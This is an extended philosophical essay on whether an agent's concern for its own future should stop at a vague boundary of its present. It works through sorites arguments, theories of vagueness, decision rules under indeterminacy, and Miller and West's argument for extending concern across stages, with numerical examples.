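An agent might have a good reason to end its concern roughly where it does but be unable to say exactly where that is. A train of thought can trail off, and James described the specious present as having a fringe. If no second is clearly the last one in the present, concern can seem to have no stopping point.

A vague boundary is different from an arbitrary one. A limit of exactly three seconds may be arbitrary, since nothing favours it over 3.1 seconds, but it isn't vague, because every moment falls clearly on one side or the other. If an agent's present instead lasts for as long as it keeps most of its current memories, beliefs and plans, there is some reason for the boundary, but it is vague, because memories and plans drop away one by one and no single loss marks the end. *Parfit on Division* describes a similar threshold for whether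 a person today has a strong psychological connection to a person yesterday. Half the normal number of links is definitely enough and a single link is definitely too few, but for some numbers in between there is no definite answer.

A vague boundary also differs from an unknown one, such as the end of a train of thought that a phone call may interrupt at any moment. On most views of vagueness, no amount of information would reveal exactly where a vague stage ends.

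Making a vague boundary exact can make it arbitrary. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* discusses the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's example of a law that requires prosecutors to bring cases "within a reasonable time". One more day can't make a reasonable delay unreasonable. But if a court faces a row of otherwise identical defendants, each of whom has waited a day longer than the last, at some point it will have to try one and release the next. Parliament could set a fixed number of days instead, but Endicott warns that precise rules can also be arbitrary if they don't reflect the reasons behind the law.

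### One second at a time

The argument that a vague boundary must give way runs as follows:

1. The agent cares about what happens in the next second.
2. If it cares about what happens in one second, it cares about what happens in the second after that.
3. So it cares about what happens in every later second.

A year contains about 31.5 million seconds, so the argument takes that many one-second steps to get from the next second to next year. Each step seems to require only a small change in what the agent cares about.

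Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. In Pummer's version, from *Sorites on What Matters*, ten billion grains of sand are a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Pummer calls the starting point the initiation premise and the claim about each step the tolerance premise.

The tolerance premise is false of an agent that cares only about its present stage. The agent cares about the next second but not about next year, so its concern must end somewhere in between, even if it ends at no exact point. *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via reverse mathematics* (2025) explains that differences too small to notice can add up to one that changes whether a description is true.

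A critic could instead make the premise about reasons, so that if the agent has reason to care about one second, it has reason to care about the next. That may be right, but it rests on the principle against arbitrary differences, which applies equally to a limit of exactly three seconds. Vagueness adds only the inference that if no second is clearly the last, then none is the last, and the same kind of inference would make a single grain of sand a heap.

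The argument also works in reverse. The tolerance premise implies that if the agent doesn't care about one second, it doesn't care about the second before it. If the agent is indifferent to what happens a year from now, it follows after about 31.5 million steps that it is indifferent to what happens in the next second. So the premise supports caring about everything no more than it supports caring about nothing. The agent's reason to care about the next second may be more obvious than any reason to ignore next year, but that is a judgement about pains and pleasures, and the vagueness of the boundary doesn't support it.

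Asgeirsson describes the same problem in a familiar argument against abortion. If abortion is permissible soon after conception, and one more day never makes a difference, it must be permissible just before birth. The argument's proponents avoid this conclusion by denying that abortion is permissible even soon after conception. But someone who handled every sorites argument this way, keeping tolerance and rejecting the starting point, would conclude that nothing is permissible.

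The forward version may feel more natural only because we usually start from now. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) models how people respond to a long series of borderline cases, using patches of colour that run from red to orange. Applied to the present, the model might have 99 borderline moments and 100 places where a line could fall. Someone asks the agent whether each moment belongs to the present, starting with the earliest. The agent answers at random, and its chance of saying yes is the share of lines still consistent with its earlier answers that include the moment. If it has said yes to the first 90 moments, only ten lines remain, and nine of them include the 91st, so the chance that it says yes again is 90 per cent. If the questioner had started with the 91st moment, the chance would have been 9 per cent.

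Starting from the far end pushes concern inward instead. An agent that has excluded every moment from the 99th down to the fourth has a 75 per cent chance of excluding the third, which it would have included 97 per cent of the time if asked about it first. Williams admits that people don't behave exactly like this. Once they say no, they often withdraw their last few yeses.

### What theories of vagueness imply for the agent

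Suppose the agent's present is a fixed block that begins at noon. The first two seconds are clearly inside it, anything more than four seconds after noon is clearly outside, and the times in between are borderline. The main theories of vagueness differ on how much the agent should care about a pain three seconds after noon, but under all of them it should not care at all about a pain five seconds after noon.

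Epistemicists think that every vague word has an exact limit, which nobody can know. On their view, there is one grain whose removal destroys the heap, and one last instant of the agent's present. The agent can then weight a pain by the chance that it falls within the present, as the agent would if its stage might end at any moment.

Sider (2002), in *Hell and Vagueness*, doubts that such a hidden line could matter much. If epistemicism is true, losing a single hair one day might make him bald for the first time. Even if he knew this, he would have no more reason to lament that hair than the one he lost the day before. Likewise, an epistemicist can say that the word "present" stops applying 2.71 seconds after noon without supposing that pains stop mattering then. The hidden line would answer the step-by-step argument by making the tolerance premise false, but it wouldn't justify a drop from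 full concern to none.

Supervaluationists think that many places to draw the line are admissible and that the facts don't single one out. Every admissible line gives the present a last moment, so the tolerance premise is false on all of them. But the last moment differs from line to line, which may explain why each step looks harmless. The philosopher David Lewis treated the limits of a person in this way, holding that two stages belong to the same person if the psychological connection between them is strong enough, but that a range of thresholds is admissible.

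Someone can accept this picture and still not know what to do about a borderline case. Williams, in *Nonclassical minds*, illustrates the problem with a "pepple", a fruit that is half pear and half apple. If you want an apple, how much should the taste of pepples count in deciding how good it would be to get one? Williams distinguishes several versions of supervaluationism that give different answers. The same answers are available for a moment that is borderline present:

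| Treatment of borderline moments | Weight one second after noon | Weight three seconds after noon | Weight five seconds after noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Count them fully | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scale them by the share of lines that include them | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Accept that their weight is indeterminate | 1 | Either 0 or 1, but not determinately either | 0 |

Ignoring borderline moments gives the agent a sharply bounded present of two seconds, and counting them fully extends it to four. Either way, the agent's concern still drops suddenly at the boundary, which the vagueness seemed to prevent.

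Scaling avoids the drop. If the admissible limits are spread evenly from two to four seconds, and we weight them like probabilities, a moment *t* seconds after noon has a weight of (4 − *t*)/2 when *t* is between 2 and 4. The weight is 0.75 at two and a half seconds, 0.5 at three and 0.25 at three and a half. These numbers depend on the assumption of an even spread. If more of the limits were close to two seconds, for example, a moment three seconds after noon would have a weight below 0.5. But a moment more than four seconds after noon gets no weight, however the limits are spread between two and four seconds.

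Theories on which truth comes in degrees can lead to the same numbers. If it is half true that the present includes the third second, for example, the agent would give it half weight. The tolerance premise is then not quite true at each borderline step, because "this second is in the present" is slightly less true of each second than of the one before.

In *Nonclassical minds*, Williams explores this kind of scaling through a case from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A person called Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet, and a person called Omega comes out. The machine disrupts Alpha so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about her own welfare. Before going in, she can either spend $100 on a party or invest it so that Omega gets $10,000.

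Let Alpha's life before the Cabinet be worth −100 units, or −90 with the party. Omega's life afterwards is worth 200 units with the money and 100 without it. If Alpha's psychological connection to Omega has strength 0.7 and she scales her concern for Omega to match, then investing is worth −100 + 0.7 × 200 = 40 and having the party is worth −90 + 0.7 × 100 = −20, so she should invest.

This result depends on assumptions that not everyone shares. Williams assumes that the strength of psychological connection matters, as Parfit thought, and that Alpha fundamentally wants a good life for *herself*. Williams argues that both can be true only if Alpha's confidence that she is Omega should exactly match the degree to which this is determinate. An agent whose present has a vague end would need a similar argument before treating the share of admissible lines as a measure of concern.

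### Acting without a settled line

Williams takes a different approach in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, where Alpha doesn't compromise between the possibilities. On a rule called Caprice, an act is permissible if it would be best on at least one admissible way of drawing the line. Under a further rule, Randomize, the agent chooses at random, and the chance of each act matches the share of lines on which it is best. Williams tries to show what would make it reasonable to choose this way, not to prove that people ought to.

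Suppose that at noon the agent can give up 1 unit immediately to gain 3 units three seconds later. The deal is worth 2 units on the half of the admissible limits that place the gain inside the present, and −1 on the half that place it outside. An agent that scales its concern by this fraction values the deal at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts. Under Caprice, the agent may accept or refuse. Under Randomize, it has a 50 per cent chance of doing each.

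These approaches differ much more if the gain rises to 300 units. The deal is then worth 149 units to the agent that scales its concern, but an agent following Randomize still refuses half the time. Accepting was already better under every admissible limit that includes the third second, and the larger gain doesn't make it better under any others. It is hard to believe that a rational agent would give so little weight to the size of the gain.

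Randomize also needs to be modified so that the agent doesn't waste its own resources. Suppose the agent buys the gain of 3 units for 1 unit at noon, and half a second later the seller offers it half a unit to cancel the deal. Cancelling is better if the gain falls outside the present, and keeping the deal is better if it falls inside. An agent that chooses at random both times has a 25 per cent chance of buying and then cancelling, which leaves it half a unit worse off wherever the present ends.

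In Williams's solution, the agent keeps track of what it has already done. When it acts in a way that only some limits support, it sets aside the others in later choices. After buying the gain, our agent considers only limits of more than three seconds, and under all of them it should keep the deal. This pushes the boundary outward in a sense, but never past four seconds. If the agent had refused the gain, it would have set aside the longer limits instead, and its present would have become shorter.

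The philosopher Adam Elga found a problem that remains even after this repair. Suppose that in the Cabinet case, investing is worth 100 units to Alpha if Alpha is Omega and −100 if not, while the party is worth 10 if Alpha is Omega and −90 if not. Someone offers Alpha a bonus of 1 unit to postpone the choice for five minutes. Alpha knows that the later choice will be random, with equal chances of investing and having the party, so postponing is worth 56 units if Alpha is Omega and −94 if not. Investing now is better than postponing if Alpha is Omega, and having the party now is better if Alpha isn't. Postponing therefore isn't best on either line, so Caprice forbids it, even though Alpha could collect the bonus and then do whatever Alpha would have done anyway.

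Williams agrees that Alpha should take the bonus. One solution is to let Alpha choose a complete plan, such as postponing and then investing, but Williams notes that ordinary agents can't plan for every situation. An agent that gave each possibility half weight wouldn't face the problem. It would value investing now at 0 and the party now at −40, and since it could expect to invest later, it would value postponing at 1. This is a good reason to prefer scaling, at least for an agent that has a sensible way to weight the admissible lines.

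### Small differences in time and small differences in concern

The tolerance premise is attractive partly because it resembles a more modest premise, that a small difference in time should make at most a small difference in concern. Pummer observes that a heap is less puzzling if we ask how much of a heap it is, since removing grains gradually makes it less of a heap. Similarly, an agent might care slightly less about each second than about the one before.

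The main argument of *Hell and Vagueness* depends on a premise of this kind. Sider argues against the view that everyone ends up in either heaven or hell, that hell is much worse, that some people go to each, and that God controls the standard for deciding who goes where. Suppose the standard were how many obscenities a person had uttered. If people's totals left no gaps, there would have to be two people who differed by a single obscenity, one in heaven and the other in hell. Sider thinks a just God couldn't allow this, because justice is proportional. *On Vague Eschatology* (2008) states the condition as requiring that people in nearly the same moral state receive nearly the same treatment.

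Switching to a standard that doesn't come in degrees wouldn't help if it had borderline cases. Sider gives the example of a drunkard who sincerely repents every Sunday and relapses every Monday. If the standard were faith, God would have to draw a line among such people, and two almost identical people would meet very different fates. Sider says this argument doesn't repeat the mistake in the argument about the heap, because the view itself rules out anything between heaven and hell. Present-stage concern with a sharp boundary is similarly all or nothing.

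Sider considers the reply that God may be generous to some people as long as nobody gets less than they deserve. The reply is based on the parable of the workers in the vineyard, in which a landowner pays everyone a full day's wage, even those who worked only an hour. Sider answers that a landowner has limited funds, and that giving a bonus is different from rescuing one person from agony and leaving behind another who is almost exactly like them.

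It isn't obvious that any of this carries over to an agent's concern for its own pains. The person who just misses heaven can complain of unfair treatment, but a pain at 12:11 isn't treated unfairly if the agent cares more about a pain at 12:09. Still, one version of the premise doesn't rely on justice. If an agent cares less about a pain *because* it is further away, then a pain that is only slightly further away should matter only slightly less. Parfit made the same objection to the man whose concern halved at exactly twelve months.

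How far the modest premise pushes concern outward depends on how quickly it lets concern fall. Only relative weights matter, so let the present moment have a weight of 1, and suppose that weight may fall by at most 0.1 per second. After *t* seconds the weight must then be at least 1 − 0.1*t*. An agent with a sharp three-second present breaks this rule. To obey it, the agent would have to give some weight to everything in the next ten seconds, but at ten seconds its concern could reach zero and stay there. Of the four offers at noon, the agent would then accept only the gain that arrives after one second, and only if that gain were at least about 1.11 times the cost.

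A lower maximum rate of decline would extend concern further. If weight could fall by at most 0.1 per hour, it would take at least ten hours to reach zero, and the agent would have to give some weight to the gain that arrives in eight hours. For concern to reach every later time at full strength, weight could not be allowed to fall at all, which is the tolerance premise again. Neither the modest premise nor the vagueness of the boundary determines the maximum rate. Even the agent whose admissible limits ran from two to four seconds, and who scaled its concern to match, would violate a maximum of 0.1 per second, because its weight falls by 0.5 per second once the borderline moments begin.

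A gradual fade also doesn't solve the other problems with stopping. Greene argued that the charge of arbitrariness applies to every discount rate. Strotz proved that a fade that moves along with the agent can still cause reversals unless it is exponential.

### Where the fade ends

The agent whose admissible limits ran from two to four seconds still has a sharp boundary of a sort, because its concern reaches zero at exactly four seconds. But if it is vague where the present ends, it is presumably also vague where the borderline moments end. Sider makes this point about faith, arguing that God couldn't avoid an arbitrary line by admitting all the borderline cases to heaven, because no sharp line separates borderline faith from a definite lack of it.

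A critic could therefore restart the step-by-step argument with "not clearly outside the present" in place of "inside the present". The new version has the same weakness as the old one, because it can also run in reverse, starting from a time clearly outside the present and concluding that the time one second nearer is clearly outside too.

The exact end of a fade usually matters much less than the exact position of a sharp boundary. If the last admissible limit were 4.2 seconds instead of 4, the weight of a moment four seconds after noon would rise from 0 to about 0.09, and the agent's replies to the four offers at noon wouldn't change. Moving a sharp boundary by the same fifth of a second could raise a moment's weight from 0 to 1.

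However, a large enough gain can make even a slight weight important. Suppose the agent can give up 1 unit for a gain of 1,000 units that arrives after 4.1 seconds. If the limits stop at 4 seconds, the gain is worth nothing to the agent, and if they stop at 4.2, it is worth about 45 units. The agent has to accept or refuse, but the vague facts about its present don't determine which it should do. *Parfit on Division* recommends leaving an indeterminate question of personal identity open until there is a good reason to settle it. An offer that is about to expire might be such a reason, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

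The agent could avoid an endpoint by letting its concern fade without ever reaching zero. For example, it could give a moment *t* seconds away a weight of exp(−0.1*t*), the same kind of curve that results when a stage has a constant chance of ending. This weight never falls by more than 0.1 per second, and it stays above zero for every later second, which matches the conclusion of the step-by-step argument. But it is only about 0.0025 after a minute, and a gain a year from now would outweigh a loss of 1 unit now only if its size in units were a number more than 1.3 million digits long.

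## Whether concern for the next stage reaches all later ones

Another argument for wider concern does not depend on where the boundary falls or how sharp it is. Kristie Miller and Caroline West argue in *Prudence and Perdurance* that every agent-stage has a reason to look after the next stage, and that this reason extends to all later stages of the same person.

They are defending perdurantism against an objection that grows out of Sidgwick's question, that it leaves my present stage with no reason to look after my later ones whatever it happens to want. Miller and West reply that its desires can supply the reason. They count both the desires a stage actually has and its "idealised" desires, the ones it would have in what it considers better conditions for reflection. For example, someone who has never thought of getting a dog may have a reason to get one, because they would want one if they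 could fully imagine life with it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A stage has a reason to promote the welfare of any stage that satisfies its desires.
2. Every agent-stage has some desires that only a later stage can satisfy.
3. The adjacent stage, which begins as the present one ends, satisfies at least some of them.
4. So every agent-stage has a reason to promote some of the adjacent stage's welfare.
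5. If a stage has a reason to promote the next stage's welfare, it also has a reason to promote the welfare of the stages after that.
6. So every agent-stage has a reason to promote some of the welfare of all its later stages.

If this is right, even thirteen-year-old Jeremy, who doesn't care what happens to him in old age, has some reason to look after the old man he will become.

### Desires that only the next stage can satisfy

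Miller and West think that having desires about the future is part of being an agent-stage, because agent-stages deliberate, intend and act. When a tired person decides to sit down, one stage wants to sit and the next one sits. They add that the first stage's desires must help cause what the second does, or the two would not be adjacent stages of one person.

Someone's only basic desire might concern the distant future. Miller and West imagine a pianist who cares only about performing at a royal gala in three years. She must still want to eat and stay alive in the meantime, and she can't reach the gala unless her next stage survives.

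The second premise is plausible for people, who are nearly always in the middle of something. But an agent-stage is supposed to last long enough to deliberate and act, so it should sometimes be able to complete a simple action, such as sitting down, without a later stage. An agent that finished everything it started within one stage would leave nothing for the next stage to do. Miller and West would say that a thing with no desires about the future isn't an agent-stage, but that definition doesn't give it a reason to care about what comes next.

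Miller and West consider a difficult case. Suppose someone wrongly believes they will die in two hours. Just before the two hours are up, they may want nothing from the future. Miller and West reply that this person still has conditional desires, since they would want many things if they believed they were going to live. They admit that this reply moves from actual desires towards idealised ones. The reply also doesn't help with an agent that has present-stage concern. If you told such an agent that it would live for another fifty years, it would still want only the next ten minutes to go well.

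### Using the next stage and caring about it

The pianist's reason to keep her next stage alive resembles a passenger's reason to keep a taxi driver awake. The passenger needs the driver to be alert but may not care whether he is happy. Miller and West accept that the reasons they describe are instrumental, so they do not claim that the pianist must care about her next stage for its own sake.

Even an instrumental reason requires an end. The pianist has an end because she cares about the gala, which lies far beyond her present stage. An agent that cares only about its present stage has no end beyond that stage, so it can't use the next stage as a means to one.

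The argument also gives a stage reason to promote only part of the next stage's welfare. In Miller and West's example, welfare consists of being healthy, wealthy, wise and attractive. Promoting any one of these would promote welfare partially, and promoting all four would promote it overall. They concede that a stage that wants to sit down might have reason to make its successor worse off in ways unrelated to sitting. Similarly, the pianist might keep her fingers supple but neglect her friends.

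They doubt that desires alone could give *every possible* stage a reason to promote the overall welfare of later ones, but they think human desires come close to doing so. I may want my dog to have a walk, and also want to be the one who walks her, which only a later stage of mine can do. Most people also want their later experiences to be pleasant because they expect to have them. This describes ordinary people fairly, but an agent without these desires would have no such reason.

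### Deferring to the desires one expects to have

Miller and West's second argument about the adjacent stage relies on a principle called reflection for desires, which says that if you expect to want something later, you should want it now, unless you expect the later desire to result from irrationality or lost evidence. For example, someone who is full after breakfast but expects to want avocado on toast at noon should already want to have it at noon.

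Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gives a version with numbers:

*D*₁(*X*) = *E*₁[*D*₂(*X*)]

Here *D*₁(*X*) is how desirable *X* is to you now, *D*₂(*X*) is how desirable it will be to you later, and *E*₁ is the average you now expect. If you think you are equally likely to value a holiday at 4 or at 10 when it comes, you should value it at 7 today.

Suppose that the next stage will want its own welfare. The present stage expects to have that desire, so by the principle it ought to have it already, and therefore has a reason to promote the next stage's welfare. But some stages might not want their own welfare. Miller and West deal with this by adopting the theory that welfare consists in getting what one wants. On that theory, helping the next stage get whatever it wants promotes its welfare.

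They defend the principle with a money pump, like the one in which the agent paid to cancel an offer and then paid again to restore it. Freddie is due to have beef for dinner on Wednesday. On Monday he pays a dollar to switch to kangaroo, although he expects that on Tuesday he will prefer beef, and on Tuesday he pays another dollar to switch back. If Freddie doesn't care about money, he could give up something else he values each time, such as 50 seconds of running.

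Arntzenius, who has a similar example about coffee and orange juice, admits that someone who foresees both payments can refuse to make the first. In a parallel dispute about belief, people who violate reflection are supposedly open to a series of bets that they are sure to lose. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that they are not open to a sure loss, properly understood.

Hedden accepts that people who violate reflection for beliefs can lose in this way but denies that this makes them irrational. He compares their earlier and later selves to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does what it judges best, and the result is worse for both. Hedden adds that if I ought to care about my later selves, this should show up in what I prefer now rather than come from an extra rule against being exploitable.

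The pump doesn't work on an agent that cares only about its present stage. If Freddie cared each day only about that day, he wouldn't pay a cent on Monday or Tuesday to change Wednesday's dinner. Freddie can be exploited because his concern already reaches as far as Wednesday, so the pump can't show that his concern should reach that far.

Arntzenius relies only on a weaker form of the principle, which is easier to accept. It says that new evidence alone shouldn't change your desires in a way you could have foreseen. A better-informed later self is like a friend who shares your aims and knows more than you do, so you should take its advice. *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that reflection for desires follows from reflection for beliefs when the change in desire is a rational response to new information. But new information isn't what makes the next stage want its own welfare. The present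 stage may know every relevant fact about the next one and still not share its desires.

Deferring to later desires that do not come from better information can be a mistake. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) imagines a fourteen-year-old who has decided to have a baby. She can predict that she will love the child and reasonably be glad she had it. It doesn't follow that she should want to have a baby now, since her life would go much better if she waited. Harman explains that beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, but what it is reasonable to prefer can change with whom we love.

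An agent with present-stage concern could say something similar. At 12:10 it will reasonably care about the ten minutes that follow, but it doesn't have that attachment yet. The comparison is imperfect, because the girl has no child to love yet, whereas the badness of a later pain doesn't seem to depend on an attachment. But anyone who objects on this ground is relying on the badness of pain, and no longer needs reflection for desires.

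### From the next stage to the one after

Miller and West recognise that concern doesn't automatically pass along a chain. I may have a reason to help my friend, who has a reason to help her cousin, but I may have no reason to help the cousin. They offer two arguments that the case is different for stages of one person.

The first argument is about anticipation. Suppose the first stage expects to be in the second stage's position, and the second expects to be in the third's. The first stage won't want to expect to feel dread. It therefore has a reason to make things go well for the third stage, so that the second has nothing to dread.

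This requires the first stage to anticipate more of the next stage's experience than the part it has in mind. Miller and West return to the person who is about to sit down. If we told this person that they would spill hot coffee on their leg as they sat, they would expect to feel the burn. If we told them they would be hungry and want a muffin, they would expect to feel that too. Miller and West conclude that a stage that anticipates some of the next stage's experiences would anticipate all of them if it had full information.

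That may be true, but an agent can anticipate an experience without minding it. The agent might fully expect the burn and not care, because the burn will come after its present stage. It could also want to avoid future dread without wanting to avoid the dreaded event. If the third stage is going to have a tooth out, the first stage could spare the second any dread by making sure it forgets the appointment, but the third stage would still lose the tooth.

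The other argument again uses the theory that welfare consists in getting what one wants, and assumes that the benefit goes to the stage that had the desire. If the first stage wants to sit and the second one sits, the first stage is better off. In the same way, the second stage's welfare depends on the third, and the third's on the fourth. Since the first stage has a reason to promote the second's welfare, it also has a reason to help the third stage provide it. Reasons pass back from later stages to earlier ones in this way all along the chain.

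Concern for the next stage need not reach all later ones, because a stage often needs its successor only to do something, which the successor can do while faring badly. If the second stage wants to finish a letter, the third can finish it with a headache. The first stage's reason to help the second may also be unrelated to what the second needs from the third. Suppose the first stage has a reason to help the second sit down, and the second also wants a muffin, which the third would have to eat. The first stage's interest in sitting gives it no reason to put a muffin within reach. The reason passes along the chain only if the first stage already has a reason to promote whatever the second wants.

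Miller and West consider their arguments open to dispute. They suggest that even if the arguments fail for some possible agents, the arguments may still work for any stage psychologically like us. An agent that cares only about its present stage is unlike us in the relevant way.

### One-step concern and recursive concern

The disagreement about the chain comes from a difference between two kinds of concern, which is easy to see in formulas. The present stage is stage 0, the next is stage 1, and so on. Let *u*ₙ be the welfare stage *n* has during its own span, and let *V*ₙ be the total of everything stage *n* values. Let *a* be the weight each stage gives to the next.

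With one-step concern, each stage cares about its own welfare and the welfare that the next stage has during its span:

*V*₀ = *u*₀ + *a* × *u*₁

With recursive concern, each stage cares about everything that the next stage values:

*V*₀ = *u*₀ + *a* × *V*₁

Since *V*₁ is itself *u*₁ + *a* × *V*₂, and so on, this expands to

*V*₀ = *u*₀ + *a* × *u*₁ + *a*² × *u*₂ + *a*³ × *u*₃ + …

The *n*-th later stage gets a weight of *a*ⁿ, although no stage directly cares about anything except itself and its immediate successor. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, show that this is the same as exponential discounting. With *a* at 0.9, the weights are:

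| Later stage | One-step concern | Recursive concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2nd | 0 | 0.81 |
| 10th | 0 | 0.35 |
| 50th | 0 | 0.005 |

Sáez-Martí and Weibull think that a rational person should respect the preferences of their future selves. They describe someone who cares about later moments of enjoyment, but not about what their later selves care about, as having "second-order myopia". They even find a kind of spite in one-step concern. If we rewrite its formula in terms of what each later stage values overall, it becomes

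*V*₀ = *u*₀ + *a* × *V*₁ − *a*² × *V*₂ + *a*³ × *V*₃ − …

With *a* at 0.9, the stage two steps ahead (stage 2) gets a weight of −0.81. I don't think this has to involve ill will. The next stage cares about stage 2, so counting everything the next stage values brings in some concern for stage 2. The negative weight cancels that concern, leaving the present stage indifferent to how stage 2 fares.

Reflection for desires would support recursive concern, because it requires a stage to adopt whatever the next stage wants. A reason to help the next stage sit down supports at most one-step concern, and only for part of that stage's welfare. In an intermediate case, if a stage took on only half of the next stage's concern for its successors, the second later stage would get a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.4, and the tenth would get less than 0.001.

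Even full recursive concern may be very short-sighted in practice. If a stage lasts ten seconds, the fiftieth later stage is only about eight minutes away. An agent with *a* at 0.9 would make a sacrifice at noon for the gain that arrives after five minutes only if the gain were about 24 times as large as the sacrifice. For the gain that arrives after eight hours, the ratio would need to be 132 digits long. To give half weight to a gain a year away, the agent would need *a* to be about 0.9999998. *Prudence and Perdurance* argues only that a stage has *some* reason to promote the welfare of later ones, which is consistent with tiny weights. *Prudence and Person-Stages* suggests that a stage may sometimes rationally discount the welfare of certain later stages, but few people would call an agent prudent if it neglected the next eight hours.

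A little direct concern for stages beyond the next makes a large difference to how much distant stages count. Suppose a stage gives a weight of 1/2 to everything the next stage values, 1/4 to everything the stage after that values, and so on, halving each time. Sáez-Martí and Weibull's formula then gives every later stage's own welfare a weight of 1/2. The second later stage, for example, gets 1/4 directly and another 1/4 through the next stage's concern for it. Direct concern shrinks with distance, but concern passed on through the stages in between offsets this.

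### Long projects without long concern

Projects can give a stage a reason to look after later ones. In a case that Miller and West take from the philosopher John Perry, I have spent years on a project and want it completed, whether by me or by someone else. My own later stages are the most likely to complete it, so I have a reason to look after them. Perry accepted that I would have no such reason to look after stages that the project does not need.

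A long project can also succeed when no stage cares about it. Suppose a mason is building a wall of 1,000 stones. Each of his stages lasts ten minutes, just long enough to lay one stone, and cares only about those ten minutes. The effort of laying a stone lowers a stage's welfare by 1 unit, and the satisfaction of seeing it in place raises it by 2. Every stage therefore gains 1 unit by laying its stone, and the wall is finished after about 167 hours of work.

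Halfway through the work, the mason's current stage would accept a net gain of 3 units to spend its ten minutes knocking the wall down, because laying another stone would bring only 1. A mason who cared enough about the finished wall would refuse. Someone who only watched the wall go up might wrongly conclude that the first mason had wanted a wall all along.

Now suppose that laying a stone brings no satisfaction, but finishing the wall brings 2,000 units. The total loss and the total gain are the same as before. The last stage would lay the last stone, but every earlier stage would lose 1 unit and gain nothing within its span. Unless the stages cooperate for some other reason, such as a belief that similar stages will all decide alike, no stage lays the first stone.

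Caring about the next stage helps, but how much depends on the kind of concern. If the reward for finishing stays at 2,000 units and the wall can be any length, these are the longest walls that different masons would start:

| What each stage cares about besides its own welfare | Longest wall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 stone |
| The next stage's own welfare, with a weight of 0.9 | 2 stones |
| Everything the next stage values, with a weight of 0.9 | 51 stones |
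| The welfare of all later stages, at full weight | 1,999 stones |

When a mason with one-step concern has three stones to lay, the first stage considers only its own effort and the next stage's, because the reward comes one stage too late to count. With recursive concern, the reward counts from any distance, but 52 stages before the end it counts too little to justify the work. An employer who paid 2 units for each stone as it was laid could get a 1,000-stone wall from any of the masons, and couldn't tell from the wall which mason had built it.
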